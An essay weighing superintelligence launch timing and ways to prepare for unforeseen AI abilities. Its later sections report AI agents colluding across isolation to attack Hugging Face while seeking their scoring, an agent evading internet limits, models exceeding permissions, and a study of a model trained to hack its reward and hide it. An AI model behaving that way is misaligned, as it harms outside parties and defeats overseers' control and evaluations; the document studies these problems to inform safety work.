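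The model's waits are probably too short, because its death rate is too high for the near future. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom's *m*₀ is 2.5%, because he treats everyone as equally likely to die in any year, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With an *m*₀ of 0.75%, people should launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 18.6%. The wait from a risk of 50% would be about 20 years, and the wait from 20% would be 11 years instead of eight months. The correct waits are somewhat shorter than this, since today's population would age in the meantime, but still much longer than Bostrom's.

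Similar reasoning works for the impersonal view, where what matters is whether humanity survives. *m*₀ becomes *h*, the chance per year that some other disaster destroys humanity, and *m*₁ drops out, so the launch point is *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*). Binder found the same balance between the two risks in a 2021 model that Bostrom cites. If *h* were 0.1% a year, people should wait until the risk from AI was just under 1%. Starting from 20%, that would take about 29 years. The figure of 10 million years is far larger because "Astronomical Waste" assumed that waiting added no danger of its own.

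### Why unlimited benefits barely change the timing

In Bostrom's model, the benefits of AI hardly affect the best time to launch superintelligence, even if they will be better than anyone can imagine. Doubling the value of life after superintelligence doubles what people lose if they die before the launch, but it also doubles what they lose if the launch kills them.

The effect is larger if people discount the future. The table uses Bostrom's formulas to show how long people should wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

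| Quality of a year of life after AI, compared with now | Wait with no discounting | Wait with a 3% annual discount |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |
| A thousand times as good | 9.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Unlimited | 9.1 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the wait for AI if life afterward is no better, because the extra centuries count for less and dying soon still counts almost fully. But if life becomes much better, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people lose more with every year they spend without that improvement.

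In the discounted column, doubling the quality of life shortens the wait by more than four years, so ordinary improvements matter. But going from a life ten times as good to an unlimited benefit shortens it by only about six months. Even for an unlimited benefit, launching immediately is best only if the risk is below about 34%. Someone who expects AI to bring unimaginable goods therefore has only slightly more reason to hurry than someone who expects it to make life ten times better.

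Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. If people are as cautious as health economics typically assumes, and life is twice as good after AI, the best wait with future years discounted rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the starting risk is 50%. When the starting risk is 20%, it rises from zero to 1.1 years.

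### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before they deploy it widely, because he expects safety researchers to learn fastest when they can study the actual system and get its help. He assumes safety progress will be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

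He would let test results decide when the pause ends. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a safety test 80% of the time. If its risk stays the same, it has less than a 1% chance of passing three tests in a row, while a system with a 20% risk has a 51% chance. Lowering the risk to 10% raises that chance only to 73%. Tests like these could catch a terrible system without showing that a better one was safe enough.

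This advice depends on developers being able to stop at the right moment. Paul Christiano worries that they won't be able to, because a rival may already have stolen the model. The advice also depends on wide deployment being the dangerous step, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. A pause just before deployment comes too late to prevent serious harm if a system can do that harm inside the company that built it.

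A badly run pause could also do harm, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. For example, pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, and chips could pile up during the pause until a sudden restart was more dangerous than steady progress. He most favors a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Such a pause can't last long when the leading companies are only a few months apart.

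Even so, Bostrom's reasoning can support longer delays than companies have offered. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait in his basic model is 2.6 years from the point when someone could launch superintelligence. Anthropic's recent delay lasted weeks.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's model is mainly about longer lives, but Charles Jones also considers wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024). He supposes that each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using AI. If the risk were 2% a year,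 the loss would be 12% and they should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more dollars to them. They should therefore stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

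Jones's second model has a single decision to use AI or not, with the whole risk coming at the start. The alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. This table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth immediately | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
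| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth doesn't justify much risk, but longer lives do. Jones explains that lives saved by medicine and lives lost in a catastrophe are measured in the same units, while extra money brings less and less satisfaction. If he is right, the case for taking large risks depends much more on discoveries that cure disease than on those that only make people richer.

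The ceiling on satisfaction is an assumption, though. Economists estimate γ from people's choices among existing goods. A discovery that gave people a new kind of experience, as Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* imagines, might raise the ceiling, but nobody can estimate by how much.

Concern for future generations can make Jones's cutoffs stricter or looser. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, counting distant generations more heavily lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same weighting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. But the choice here is again between AI now and no AI at all. If people can make AI safer first, later generations could have long lives without anyone accepting so high a risk.

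In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones leaves out safety progress but notes that a delay might be worthwhile if it lowers the risk. Tom Houlden added this possibility in his extension of the paper. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. After the correction, the optimal choice in some cases was to pause.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord questions a more general argument for speed, that because progress has made life better, getting everything a year sooner would be good. He shows that whether this is true depends on what eventually ends humanity.

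Suppose a civilisation lasts five years, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If its progress moves forward by a year and an asteroid still destroys it on the same date, it gets 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. But if it destroys itself with a weapon it invents after reaching level 5, faster progress also brings the weapon a year sooner. The total is then 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, or 14, because the civilisation loses its first year and gains nothing at the end. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer overall.

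Ord says historians can show how much progress has improved lives without showing whether it also brings humanity's end closer. He doesn't claim that faster progress is bad. Models with an endless future hide the possible harm of an earlier end, because there is always another, better year to bring forward. Discounting can hide it too, by giving little weight to the people who live at the end.

Very large benefits matter much more here than they do in Bostrom's timing model. Suppose humanity's final years will be ten times as good as the present. Moving progress forward by a year always gives up one present year, worth 1. If the end date is fixed, it also adds a final year worth 10, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%. If the final years are a thousand times as good, any chance above 0.1% is enough. Someone who expects an unimaginably good future therefore has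 a serious argument for speed.

The argument works only if faster progress doesn't also increase the chance of an early catastrophe. In Ord's example, all progress moves forward together, including safety research and institutions. AI companies might instead speed up capabilities without laws keeping up, which would be worse than his example. The outcome could also be better if AI helps people build defences sooner. Ord concludes that people may need to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others, an approach Bostrom calls differential technological development.

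### A patient who never agreed

Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper object to the surgery comparison because a heart patient can refuse an operation. A company that launched superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people, few of whom would have agreed. Some don't want to live for centuries, or would hate living in a world they couldn't understand. Bostrom accepts that his model leaves out some of people's preferences, but replies that he is examining one moral view at a time and that the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on it. Delay also lacks everyone's consent, since someone with incurable cancer may not have agreed to wait. The lack of consent in both cases is a reason to leave the decision to public institutions.

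Others object that leaving out future people practically guarantees the result, since large risks look acceptable if only living people matter and only superintelligence can save them from death. Bostrom answers that he has used the impersonal view elsewhere, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. Critics reply that living people themselves care whether humanity continues.

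Even a little concern for humanity's survival considerably changes how long people could wait. Suppose they would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make that survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months, which would reduce the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6.4%. A person could think this delay worthwhile without accepting "Astronomical Waste".

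The model also doesn't show how the interests of old and young people conflict. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying within a year. If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year, the waiting rule implies that this person should accept a launch at a risk of about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that the model assumes a successful launch would bring, so by the same rule she has no reason to accept any risk yet. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that policies which give priority to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

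That argument assumes that those people would receive the benefits. Bostrom writes that *x* can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In his simplest model, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would then be worthwhile, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. His medium level of risk aversion would lower the cutoff only to about 93%. Most people would regard such a launch as mass murder, yet a comparison of average years of life can justify it.

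Failure could also be worse than death, for example if powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the cutoff would drop from 97% to about 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would make a longer delay worthwhile. He estimates that if people knew age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of death than they now face in waiting ten. Critics complain that he gives no probability for such a breakthrough. Narrower AI might help produce one, but slow clinical trials would delay cures from any source, including superintelligence.

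### The numbers nobody has

Demographers know how many people die each year, and economists have estimated what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Almost everything else in these models is a guess. Nobody has measured the chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, how long people would live if it went well, or the yearly risk that something else will destroy humanity. Nobody has data on how much satisfaction people would get from being 55 times richer than Americans are today. How far to discount the future and whether to count people who may never exist are moral choices, which measurement alone can't settle.

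The most important unknown for timing is probably *k*, the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's basic model assumes that the risk falls every year, but developers keep building more capable systems while researchers try to make them safe. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, so it is uncertain whether the risk even fell over the past year.

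## Preparing for capabilities nobody has described

Researchers can use extra time well only if they know what to work on. Someone preparing for "a capability nobody has described" doesn't know whether to build a flood wall, train more doctors or change a law.

### Early ignorance and late evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general. When an invention is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

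Around 1930, for example, refrigerator manufacturers began replacing poisonous and flammable coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which seemed safe by every test anyone thought relevant. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. More careful testing in 1930 would hardly have helped, since nobody had a reason to ask how coolants might affect the stratosphere.

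Collingridge's answer to this problem was to prefer technologies that people could correct quickly and cheaply after a mistake, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve it. By that standard, a frontier model that runs only on its developer's servers has an advantage over CFCs, because the developer can change or withdraw it within hours. That advantage ends if the company publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them, because nobody can then withdraw the model.

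The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote with more than 100 experts, describes a related "evidence dilemma". Officials who act on thin evidence may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. A United Nations panel of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs, gave a similar warning in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The panel added that existing safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose. So waiting may not produce the evidence unless someone makes companies share it.

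Developers and governments have four main ways to prepare, which differ in how much anyone has to know beforehand:

| Method | What people look for | Must someone name the danger first? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A listed dangerous ability | Yes |
| Open-ended testing, staged release and outside evaluators | Anything unexpected | No, but someone has to recognise it |
| General defences | Often nothing in particular | Only the route by which harm could arrive |
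| Limits on pace | The level of a general measure | No, but someone has to choose the level |

### Thresholds for listed dangers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began with the same basic idea. The company lists abilities that would be dangerous, tests each new model for them, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has any of those abilities.

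The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company had to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

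GPT-6 Astra is an example of this method working much as OpenAI intended. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed Astra as the first model it had rated Critical. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities.

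A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger eases the evidence dilemma, because it doesn't wait for proof. But the warning was short, since OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, only seven months earlier. A company that needed a year to build the safeguards for Critical would have had to start before any of its models reached High.

But nobody can try to rule out a danger they haven't thought of. OpenAI's rules for adding a category required the danger to be plausible and measurable, among other things, which excludes anything nobody has described. Even a listed category can be too narrow. OpenAI wrote its 2025 cyber thresholds mainly around software flaws and attacks on well-defended systems, while the discoveries that hastened the move to post-quantum encryption were in cryptography. Mowshowitz sees that episode as a sign that AI will gain abilities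 people "were not considering in advance", some of which will seem obvious afterwards.

A threshold also protects people only if the company keeps its promise. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the commitment is now weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

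In November, Anthropic delayed its next model, although no threshold in its weakened policy required it to. The delay gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic can stop doing more than its policy requires at any time.

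### Searching without a list

Open-ended testers give a model tools and varied tasks and look for anything strange. If they find nothing alarming, the company can release the model to a few users first and watch what happens. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, can look at training and internal use as well as the finished model.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors find hidden problems. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer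 would, and did not find it. Four teams are a very small sample, but the result fits common sense.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch even with good access. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks. Testers who run 300 tasks have a 26% chance of seeing it, and running 3,000 raises the chance to 95%. If they miss it and customers run a million tasks, the model will do it about 1,000 times.

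This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them, and expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, independently assess its models and safety practices. According to Global News, METR reported the following month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders could hardly have established that from the finished models alone. OpenAI has also announced a form of embedded evaluation. But Mowshowitz argues that neither company gives evaluators the full access of an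 employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Without that access, outsiders mostly have to trust the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it delayed, or will see when the run begins. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which it exempts from its 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next. The post does accept that there was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law was thus a better check on this safety promise than any AI law.

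Staged release has a different limit. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which kept the public from misusing it during those months, but holding a model back does nothing about harm it causes before any customer can use it.

### The July attack and the pauses

A test for dangerous abilities became dangerous itself in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

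METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work. OpenAI was already testing for hacking skill, so a longer list of dangerous skills would not have helped much. The surprise was that so many agents cooperated and that they targeted the test.

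OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says it has strengthened its monitoring and security, including the isolation of its models. Anthropic reviewed its own records and disclosed that since April its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

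These changes did not end the problem at OpenAI. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any tool use by them. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do.

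*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, Sol, by late November. OpenAI had promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The release shows that the company was satisfied with its safeguards, but gives outsiders little evidence of whether they are adequate.

The reason for shelving GPT-6.1 is encouraging for anyone worried about unlisted dangers, because testers can check whether a model did something without permission and don't have to predict what it would do. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar test on an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

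Computer security already relies on this approach. A bank gives a new clerk access to the few files the job requires, rather than trying to list every file the clerk shouldn't open. But authorised work can still lead to a harmful discovery. A model asked to study cryptography could find a way to break a cipher without exceeding its permissions.

### Defences against many threats

Some defences work even if nobody knows which threat is coming. The air filters Vitalik Buterin favours can trap viruses that don't exist yet. Hospitals with paper copies of essential records can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, no matter who carried it out or how. Many of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless.

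Pachocki thinks companies have only a short time to repair the world's software before attackers catch up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls this period the "defenders window". A single company may have a lot to repair, as the 18,000 security issues at Anthropic show. Many hospitals and water utilities have no comparable team of engineers, and they can't stop treating patients or pumping water while they fix their software.

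Some defences that look general still rely on lists. Companies that make DNA to order often compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers found the gap before any attacker is known to have used it, but they were looking for variations on dangers already on the list.

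Even a general defence covers only some of the ways harm can reach people. An air filter doesn't protect against contaminated food, and secure software doesn't help if a model persuades an administrator to hand over the password. Using general defences to prepare for an unknown danger means covering as many routes as possible, which costs more than preparing for one known threat. Governments can at least set priorities by asking where failure would be hardest to reverse.

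### A limit that names no danger

Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers agree on a level of general ability that none of them will pass until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He would base the level partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would not use a list of capabilities.

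Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. At each point in a text the model has not seen before, it gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that really came next, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then

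log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

where the last term in the sum is for the *N*th token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

The table shows Free Press Journal's summary of what OpenAI observed as its scores fell. The middle column converts each score into a number of equally likely tokens.

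| Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached in this account) | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is unusually frank for a company building the models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale.

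The biggest weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining. Developers then improve models with reinforcement learning, which can make them much more capable without changing their perplexity score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its first models that reason at length before answering.

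Pachocki acknowledges this, along with other problems that Mint's *Explained* lists. Companies use different training data and test texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small drop in score could mean a large gain in ability.

A model can also get a better perplexity score while being right less often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the score depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose two models each choose between two answers ten times. The first is right nine times but always 99.9% confident, so its one mistake is penalized heavily and it scores 0.69. The second is right only seven times but always 70% confident, and it gets a better (lower) score of 0.61.

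Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own pretraining curve. That curve also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Even so, two rival companies have now, for the first time, published data they would normally keep secret so that they can discuss a shared limit.

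How soon anyone would reach such a limit is uncertain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation. On this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI itself attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation. If that is right, the fast rate may not last. But a regulator who assumed it would slow down could end up with months to prepare instead of years.

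General measures might instead make models look more capable than they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. A limit based on a general measure might therefore hold back models that pose little danger. People would lose some benefits during the delay, though they could raise the limit once they saw the mistake.

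Amodei's outline for a law uses a broader version of the same method. According to InfoCom, the government could block the training or use of a model if its abilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for pacing. Pachocki's plan still lacks the two things it most needs. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and nobody has shown how to test whether a new monitoring method works on abilities that haven't appeared yet.

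### Laws and the dangers they list

The EU's AI Act gives officials some power over dangers that nobody listed. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

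The Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. A danger that nobody could reasonably foresee may therefore fall outside the definition until it causes harm. A voluntary code of practice goes a little further. It lists four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and developers who follow it also search for others. The 10²⁵ figure has a weakness too, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity would be a better basis for limits than computing alone.

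California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also come from a model helping with mass-casualty weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The last of these could cover many abilities nobody has described. But Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and uses its own policy in practice.

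New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A reporting duty can cover a danger the law doesn't list, after something has gone wrong, if the law defines "incident" broadly enough. California's narrow definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. California could have required a report of a similar attack mainly under its clause on models that deceive their developers, and lawyers could argue about whether that clause applied. Wording matters in the same way for Illinois's SB 315 and any other state law on frontier AI.

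The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. None of these depends on a list of dangers, so a good auditor could raise an alarm about one nobody had listed. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company backing out of its commitments could put the public at risk.

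In September the United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, a step Amodei applauds. Officials can use such a channel for an event that no treaty anticipated. It might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it won't prevent the event itself.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They want to rule out whole classes of unknown danger at once. Officials wouldn't have to predict what a superintelligence might do, but they would have to decide which systems count as one, and people would give up any beneficial discoveries it might have made.

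### What can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask which problems people have to work on now and which can wait until AI can help. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. At that speed, governments would have had about 16 months, instead of 13 years, between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty limiting them.

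MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that preparation for some problems can wait, particularly those that will arise only after trustworthy AI advice is available. If a superintelligence will soon be able to design better treaties and vaccines than people can, work on them now may be wasted. But waiting fails for problems that arrive earlier, such as an AI takeover or a small group using AI to seize power, and for those where the chance to act will disappear. For example, countries might agree today to share power or resources in space fairly because none of them knows which will benefit most. Once one country has a clear lead, it has less reason to agree.

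Physical and political preparations also take time, and AI may not speed them up. Suppose a defence requires two years of research and three years of construction. If AI does the research ten times as fast, the whole project still takes 3.2 years. If the danger arrives two years after the AI, the defence will be late unless people have started building factories or training staff beforehand. They could do that without knowing exactly what the factories would have to make.

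The most useful distinction for dangers nobody has described is probably between work that can wait and work that must be done in advance. People can leave much of the analysis of an unknown capability until it appears, when AI may help explain it. Before then, they need spare manufacturing capacity, officials with legal power to act quickly, and AI advice they have reason to trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to start using AI for forecasting and decisions early, since officials can't benefit from good advice they don't know how to use.

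Their argument depends on alignment going well enough for people to trust the AI's help. Alignment therefore can't simply wait for superintelligence, although researchers might do much of the work with less capable AI systems.

### Getting AI to check AI

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave an AI agent the same task as Marks's human teams, which was to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The success rate rose to 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

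This is promising, because a company could run thousands of such agents on every new model, and the frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable than the one Anthropic used. But the models being examined would be far more capable too, and may be better at hiding things. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts it will do so fast enough to keep up if pretraining speeds up as much as it could.

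Audit results are harder to check than mathematical ones, because no program can confirm that a model has no dangerous goals the way Lean can confirm a proof. An AI auditor might also miss a flaw that it and the model it examines both acquired in training.

People can partly test the auditing agents by planting flaws and counting how many the agents find, as Bricken's team did. If the agents found 95 of 100 planted flaws, a company would have some reason to trust them with flaws of the same kind. But someone had to think of each flaw to plant it. The people in the original experiment also knew there was something to find, whereas someone auditing a new frontier model doesn't.
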